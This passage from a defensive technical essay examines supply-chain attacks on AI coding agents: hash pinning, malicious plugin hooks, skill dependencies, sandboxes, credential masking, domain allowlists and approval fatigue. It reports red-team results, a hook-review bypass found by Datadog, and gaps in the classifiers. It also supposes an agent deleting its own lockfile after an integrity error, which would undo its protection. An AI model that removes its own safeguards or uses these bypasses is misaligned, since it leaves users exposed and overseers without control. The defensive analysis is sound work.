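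Most repositories still use SHA-1, an older hash function. According to Git's documentation, researchers demonstrated a practical SHA-1 collision, meaning two different files with the same hash, in February 2017. In *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, Chacon (2026) estimates that making one today costs a few tens of thousands of dollars.

A collision doesn't help someone who only redirects traffic, because the attacker has to create both files together, get the harmless one into the project, and swap in the other after someone has pinned the commit. To replace a file that an honest developer wrote, an attacker needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same hash. With SHA-1, finding one by trial and error would take about 2^160 attempts, or about 5 × 10^20 years at 10^20 attempts per second.

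Collisions still matter if a project accepts code from strangers. Since version 2.13.0, Git has used a hardened form of SHA-1 that resists the 2017 attack. Reis (2026), in *Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection*, explains that such software looks for signs of a manufactured collision while it computes the hash. Git 3.0 will use SHA-256 for new repositories, but its developers haven't set a release date, and DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon* reports that GitHub didn't support such repositories as of September 2026. Chacon thinks the drawbacks of the change will far outweigh its benefits. The change would make little difference to a redirected download, since a full SHA-1 identifier already stops the substitution.

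Ginesin found a different weakness, in signed commits. One common type of signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). If that pair is valid, so is (r, n − s), where n is a public constant. Anyone can calculate this second pair without the private key. The signature is part of the commit, so substituting the second pair produces a different commit identifier for the same files. GitHub marked both versions as verified.

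This could cause a lockfile rebuilt from a hostile mirror to record an unfamiliar identifier for unchanged code, but, as Ginesin stresses, it doesn't let an attacker put different files under a pinned identifier. It also weakens blocklists, because if a company blocks a malicious signed commit by its identifier, an attacker can publish the same commit again under another one.

A pinned commit can also take effect too late. *Git security vulnerabilities announced* (Newren, 2026) describes six flaws that the git project fixed in November 2026. One of them let a malicious repository run code during a recursive clone, which also downloads the other repositories that a project includes (Pogorelec, 2026, *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones*). An agent that makes a recursive clone before switching to the pinned commit may already have run the attacker's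 code. It is safer to keep git up to date and fetch the pinned commit directly into an empty repository.

### Private mirrors

A company can keep copies of approved packages on its own server and set its machines to download from there. Its agents then make no requests to the public registry that an attacker could redirect. Existing lockfiles don't need to change, because npm reads the public registry's address in a lockfile as "the currently configured registry", according to its *package-lock.json* documentation. The recorded hashes still apply, so someone who breaks into the company's server can't alter a package that a project has already locked.

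But the mirror must itself download each package, and if an attacker redirects that download, the mirror serves the malicious copy to every machine that requests it. The company should therefore check signatures when it adds a package, or compare the package's hash with one obtained over another network. Some mirrors automatically fetch any package the first time someone requests it, which saves work but means nobody has approved the package.

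A smaller team can get a similar effect by copying its dependencies into its own repository, a practice called vendoring. Installation then needs no downloads. Both methods require someone to review and add each update.

### Tool servers started from the latest version

Agent setups often start a tool server with a command that downloads a package and runs it. If the command specifies the latest version, the agent may run new code whenever the publisher releases it. Kapner and colleagues' count of public setups suggests this is fairly common. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that the protocol doesn't check the integrity of tools by default.

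Adding an exact version number to the command prevents unexpected upgrades, but the host still has no hash recorded in advance, and the package's own dependencies can change. According to npm's documentation, npm ignores a lockfile that a publisher ships inside a package from version 12 onward. A team can fix both problems by adding the tool server to a project with a lockfile, installing it with `npm ci`, and having the agent start the local copy.

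None of this works for a remote tool server, whose code runs on someone else's machine. The agent can check the server's identity, but the operator can change the program at any time.

### Skills and what they depend on

A hash of a skill's folder fixes its instructions and bundled scripts, but not anything the skill tells the agent to download. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analysed 1,434,046 skills from public GitHub repositories to measure how much they tell agents to download. They wrote a program that finds dependencies in a skill's text and code, and tested it on 500 skills that people had labelled. In that test, 92% of the dependencies it reported were real, and it found 98% of the real ones.

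The program found that 36.6% of skills depended on a package, an outside service or another skill, but only 1.4% had a field for declaring dependencies. Only 20.1% included their own version number. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 listed no packages, but it depended on 1,754 of them through the three other skills it listed.

Jia and colleagues also found axios, the JavaScript package that attackers compromised in March 2026, in the dependencies of 3,413 skills. In 98% of those skills, it came only through another dependency. This doesn't mean anyone received the malicious versions, but the install instructions often named no version, so an agent following them would have taken whatever the registry offered that day. Jia and colleagues recommend that skill developers keep a record, like a lockfile, of the exact version and source of everything a skill reuses.

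Even a skill with complete pins doesn't determine what the agent will run. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared the commands written in about 40 skills with the commands an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 ran while following them. In one run, 3.2% of 93 commands matched the text exactly, and 36.6% were of a kind that didn't appear in the skill's code examples. Some were downloads that the agent had put together itself. The sample is small and narrowly chosen, but it shows that checking the skill file can't replace checking each download.

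### Hooks

A hook is a command that the agent software runs at a set point, such as the start of a session or after a file changes. The software runs it directly, so the model cannot refuse it.

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) explains that since version 0.129.0 Codex has pinned each hook by hashing its exact definition, and skipped the hook until the user reviews it, except for hooks that an administrator manages. Any change to the definition requires a new review. But the hash doesn't cover the scripts that the definition calls, so if a user trusts a hook that runs `check.sh`, someone can later replace the contents of `check.sh` without a new review. A hook that downloads a script each time would be worse, because an attacker who redirects the traffic could change the script while the definition stays the same.

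Datadog also found a way to bypass the review. A project's settings can name a local tool server, which Codex starts as soon as the user trusts the project, before the first prompt. In Datadog's test, starting the server ran a script from the repository without using a hook. Claude Code has no comparable review of hooks.

In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when an update adds a malicious hook to a harmless plugin (a package of extensions for an agent). They wrote 40 attacks, such as stealing credentials or altering source code, and ran each with 25 combinations of agent software and model. Of the 1,000 runs, 77.0% had the full intended effect. Across the seven agents, the rate ranged from 52.5% for Claude Code to 92.5% for Hermes, and none explicitly blocked a run.

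These rates apply only when the user had installed the plugin and received the update, so they don't measure how often such an attack would succeed overall. The 65.0% result for Codex seems inconsistent with the review that Datadog describes, unless the researchers used an older version or approved the hooks beforehand.

In a separate test on Claude Code, the attack succeeded in 46 of 50 cases. Li and colleagues calculated that it would never succeed if new hooks couldn't inherit the user's trust in the plugin, because the hooks wouldn't load. This calculation leaves out users who would approve the hooks anyway. Three scanners together missed 19 of 40 malicious plugins. The researchers therefore recommend separate approval for each changed hook, and signatures that also cover the code the hook runs. An attacker who redirects a plugin's update request could send the same kind of update, unless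 the agent software has pinned the plugin by commit or hash.

### Late fixes and other costs

A pin blocks security fixes as well as attacks. One developer told Gamage and colleagues that the newest compatible versions tend to be better than whatever a lockfile has accumulated over six months. Most of the developers interviewed used tools that automatically propose updates, but updates still arrive with some delay. That delay can also protect a project. For example, a project that installed strictly from an older lockfile on 31 March 2026 would not have received the malicious axios releases.

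If an attacker is already redirecting the traffic when npm first records a package's hash in the lockfile, npm will accept the malicious package from then on. Removing the package from the registry may not end the problem, because a private mirror can keep serving a copy that still matches the hash. Copies of skills can also outlast a removal. Jia and colleagues found copies of a known malicious skill, clawhub1, in another repository, where other skills could still depend on them.

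Pinning a hash doesn't work for content that has to change, such as a weather forecast or today's documentation, because the right hash isn't available in advance. An agent fetching such content has to rely on HTTPS. If a publisher updates `install.sh` every week at the same address, each update fails the hash check just as a tampered file would, and people may get used to replacing the hash without asking why it changed. Publishers can avoid this by giving each release its own permanent address.

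### Can the agent remove its own protection?

An agent that can edit its lockfile can undo the protection. A developer in Gamage and colleagues' study said that when an installation goes wrong, people usually delete the installed packages and the lockfile and try again. An agent that gets an EINTEGRITY error could easily do the same. If its traffic were still being redirected, the attacker's server would then supply both the package and its new hash.

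npm doesn't try to prevent this. In 2021 someone reported that `npm ci` could install packages even when the lockfile disagreed with the project's dependency list. Tenable's *CVE-2021-43616* records the npm team's reply that stopping an attacker who can write to the project's files is outside the tool's scope. That is a fair limit for a package manager, but a coding agent normally has exactly this access.

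Code review is unlikely to catch the change, since none of the developers who discussed reviewing lockfiles paid attention to the hashes. Two Rust developers instead rebuilt the lockfile themselves and compared the results, which would expose a hash from a redirected download as long as their own connection wasn't also redirected. But by then the malicious package may already have run on the agent's machine.

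It is better to keep the approved lockfile where the agent can't write to it, and have a separate program install from that copy. The agent can propose a new package, and a machine on another network can fetch it and record the hash for a person to approve. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a similar rule for skills, under which the agent can't edit a skill during a session without a person's approval, and an edited skill needs checking again before the next session. An agent with a shell could still fetch a new package with curl, so these rules work best when the private mirror is the only download server the agent can reach.

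### The defences compared

The table covers each defence on its own, again using `install.sh` as the example. For the pinned commit, we assume that the agent takes the script from the project's git repository.

| Attack | HTTPS | Checksum on the same server | Hash held in advance | Publisher's signature | Pinned commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False DNS answer | Stops it, if the tool checks certificates | No | Stops it | Stops it, except for old releases | Stops it |
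| Fraudulent but valid certificate | No | No | Stops it | Stops it, except for old releases | Stops it |
| Compromised web host | No | No | Stops it | Stops it if the signing key is elsewhere, except for old releases | Stops it |
| Malicious release by the publisher | No | No | Only while the pin stays on a clean release | No | Only while the pin stays on a clean release |

If the attacker creates the false DNS answer by changing the domain's official records, they can probably get a certificate too, and the second row applies.

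The signature column applies to hosts that already had the publisher's real key before the attack. Pinning the version as well, or using signed version lists that expire, keeps out old releases.

Pinning to a hash or commit can keep out a malicious release because the pin still refers to an earlier version. This protection lasts until someone updates the pin, and there is none if the first pinned version was already malicious. The commit identifier also has to come from a safe source. If the agent copies it from a README on a redirected website, it protects no better than a checksum hosted on the same server as the download.

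Every entry covers only `install.sh` itself, not the files that the script downloads when it runs.

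## What limits the damage if a malicious script runs?

A malicious `install.sh` can do anything on the host that the agent's own commands can do. The damage depends on which files, credentials and networks those commands can reach, and on which of the script's changes persist after the task.

### What the script can reach

According to eWeek, access to the developer's account in the 0DIN demonstration could have given the attacker source code, API keys, GitHub tokens, AWS credentials, SSH keys and browser sessions. An attacker with a stolen browser session can use a website while logged in as the developer, without knowing the password.

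The script can also connect to anything the laptop can. On an office network or VPN, this may include internal servers that trust every machine on the network. On a rented cloud machine, the script may be able to request the machine's credentials from the cloud provider, even if no file on the machine contains a password.

The script can persist by changing the agent's settings or memory. For example, a hook added to the settings could run at the start of every later session, and a line added to the agent's memory would become part of later prompts. Deleting `install.sh` or ending the redirection would not undo either change.

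### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files a command can read or change and where it can connect. The operating system enforces these limits while the command runs, so they still apply even if everyone thinks the script is genuine. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask.

Restricting which files a malicious script can change makes it harder for the script to persist. In Codex's default sandbox, commands can change files only in the project and temporary folders, excluding the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders. Claude Code's sandbox similarly protects Claude Code's settings, skills and hooks. Memory and instruction files are harder to protect because the agent may need to edit them, but a team can review changes to them as it reviews code.

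Limits on reading are looser. By default, the sandboxes of Codex, Claude Code and Cursor let commands read files outside the project, and Anthropic warns that these can include credential files. All three have stricter settings. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes beta profiles for Codex that can block access to folders such as `~/.ssh`.

Some programs also run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so hooks and local tool servers have the user's full access. If an attacker redirects a tool server's download to a malicious version, the sandbox won't contain it, but running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine will. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of sandboxing a tool server.

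If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux machine lacks a required program, commands run without it unless an administrator has changed this default. Since version 0.150.0, Codex's Linux and Windows sandboxes have blocked files whose permissions they can't determine, whereas earlier versions let commands open them (Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*).

A team can limit the damage by using a disposable sandbox, which it deletes after each task along with anything the script installed there. But changes to the project folder may remain. Docker's *Default security posture* explains that its agent sandboxes use the developer's real project folder by default, so changes appear on the host immediately. A malicious script could alter a build file that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. It is safer to give the sandbox its own copy of the project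 and review the changes before copying them back.

### Keeping credentials away from the script

An agent that only runs tests doesn't need the developer's AWS keys, so the simplest protection is to leave them out of its environment. If a task does need a credential, the team can issue one that covers a single repository and expires after an hour. If an attacker steals it and the team finds out ten days later, the attacker could still have misused it for up to an hour, but a 90-day token would have worked for all ten days.

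A credential can also stay outside the sandbox while the agent's commands use it. Claude Code's masking feature gives commands only a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value into their requests. A script that copies the placeholder can't use it elsewhere. The script can still make requests with the credential while it runs, so the credential's permissions should be narrow too.

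With masking, the proxy inserts a credential's real value into requests to every permitted domain unless the user specifies which hosts may receive it. If example.org is permitted and an attacker has redirected it, the attacker could receive the developer's GitHub token. Restricting the token to GitHub's own address prevents this.

The agent also needs a credential for its model provider. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal Codex's credentials. A team can avoid this by running the agent outside the container and only its commands inside.

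### Lists of permitted domains

Many sandboxes send all network traffic through a proxy that allows connections only to listed domains. This does little to stop a redirected download, because the domain in a request for `https://example.org/install.sh` is still example.org when the attacker's server responds. The policy gate that blocked every changed installer address in the relay tests would also allow this download.

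Claude Code's sandbox proxy checks the requested domain name but by default doesn't decrypt the connection, so curl has to check the server's certificate. That check stops an attacker without a valid certificate from delivering the script, but the script gets through if the agent skips the check by using `-k` or plain HTTP.

Some proxies also check the address that a name resolves to. Codex's optional network proxy refuses names that resolve to private addresses, even if the names are on the list. This could stop a false DNS answer that points to another laptop on the café Wi-Fi, but not one that points to a public server. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who intercepts packets sent to the correct address.

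The list is more useful against data theft. If the script tries to send a stolen token to a domain that isn't on the list, the proxy blocks the connection. It would also have blocked the connection that gave the 0DIN attacker a command line, unless the attacker's server was on the list.

But while the redirection lasts, the attacker also receives anything the script sends to example.org, which the allowlist permits. The script can skip its own certificate check for this connection, but a company proxy that verifies certificates would block the connection unless the attacker has a valid certificate for example.org. Broad entries weaken the allowlist further, and Anthropic warns that allowing a domain such as github.com can give attackers ways to steal data.

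### Downloading first and running offline

A team can remove most of this risk by cutting off the network before any downloaded code runs. First, a container without secrets downloads the files and checks their hashes or signatures, but doesn't run them. The code then runs with no network connection, so a malicious script can't send data out or fetch more code.

Codex's cloud version cuts off the network too late to contain a malicious script that runs during setup. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts have full internet access, so a redirected `install.sh` can steal any secrets available at that stage.

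With npm, a team can install packages without running their installation scripts by using `npm ci --ignore-scripts`, then run those scripts offline with `npm rebuild`. Some scripts will fail because they need to download more files, as `install.sh` does when it fetches its main program. Someone has to add those files to the initial download or put them on a private mirror. This is inconvenient for agents, which often discover a missing dependency halfway through a task.

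A script without a network connection can still add a backdoor to the project, and the backdoor leaves the container when someone accepts the changes. The script could also wait for the network to come back, so the team should delete the container without reconnecting it.

### What a person can catch

An approval prompt can show a suspicious option such as `-k` or an unfamiliar domain, but it looks normal when only the server's response has changed.

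People also get worse at checking prompts as a session goes on. In Anthropic's study, paid testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. The difference may be partly because most requests are harmless, but it suggests that people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to many small ones.

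Many users also turn approvals off. Until April 2026, Codex users had to choose between frequent approvals and full access, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let the agent run essentially any code without approval.

Approval is more useful when a sandboxed script tries to connect to a new domain. If Claude Code's sandbox is on and the user reviews actions manually, Claude Code pauses the command and asks about the domain. The user then learns something about what the downloaded script does that they couldn't learn from the original command. An installer from example.org that contacts an unrelated domain is suspicious, although many genuine installers use several domains.

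Automatic reviewers have similar limits. Claude Code's classifier blocks options such as `--insecure` by default, but it doesn't receive command output, including any script the agent has printed. Cursor's classifier can open a script on disk before deciding whether to let it run (Cursor's *Run Modes*). That might catch a crude malicious `install.sh` if the agent saved it first, but the classifier can't open a script piped straight into bash, because it isn't on disk.

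### Default settings in 2026

The table shows the defaults for agents running on a developer's own machine, with the date of the information. The Codex column assumes a project under version control.

| Setting | Codex, 31 August | Claude Code, 24 November | Cursor, 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Asks the user before a command leaves the sandbox | A classifier reviews most commands | Commands run in the sandbox if possible, and a classifier reviews most others |
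| Shell sandbox | On | Off (as of 21 October) | On |
| Network access for commands | Off | No sandbox limits | Listed domains, including common package registries and GitHub |
| Reading files outside the project | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

These settings change often. On 20 August, Codex removed its strictest approval policy, "untrusted". Vaughan says this policy required approval for every command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. Anthropic says Claude Code's default applies to interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code from version 2.1.283. Cursor made its current mode the recommended default on 29 May.

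By default, Codex, Claude Code and Cursor differ in how they install a package that the project already lists. Codex has to ask the user because the installation needs the network. Claude Code's classifier allows it, and any installation script then runs with the developer's full access. Cursor can install the package inside its sandbox. If an attacker has replaced the package and the download checks have failed, the malicious code can therefore reach more in Claude Code than in the other two, unless the user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox. However, Claude Code's classifier blocks piping `install.sh` into bash by default.

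### The same script in two set-ups

Suppose an attacker has redirected traffic for example.org and the agent receives a malicious `install.sh`. In the first set-up, the agent runs on a developer's laptop with auto-approval on and no sandbox. In the second, the script runs in a disposable container that holds a copy of the project but no credentials. The agent software is outside the container, and the network is off by the time the script runs.

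| What the script could obtain or change | Laptop on auto-approval | Disposable container without secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Every project on the laptop | A copy of one project |
| Credentials | API keys, GitHub and AWS credentials, SSH keys and browser sessions | None |
| Internal network | Anything the laptop can reach, including over a VPN | None |
| Agent's settings and memory | Can change them for later sessions | Can't reach the real ones |
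| Sending data to the attacker | Possible immediately | Not possible while the network is off |
| Lasting changes | Backdoors on the laptop and in its projects | Only changes that someone copies out of the container |

If the script ran on the laptop, the developer should assume that the attacker has copied every credential it could read. Recovery means reinstalling the operating system, replacing those credentials from another machine, and checking whether the attacker used them, for example to push code with the GitHub token.

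If the script ran in the container, the developer deletes the container and discards or carefully reviews any changes that came out of it. If the team had left the network on and allowed access to example.org, the script could also have sent the attacker the project's code, including any passwords stored in its files. To keep secrets out of the container, the team therefore has to remove those passwords from the copy of the project inside it.
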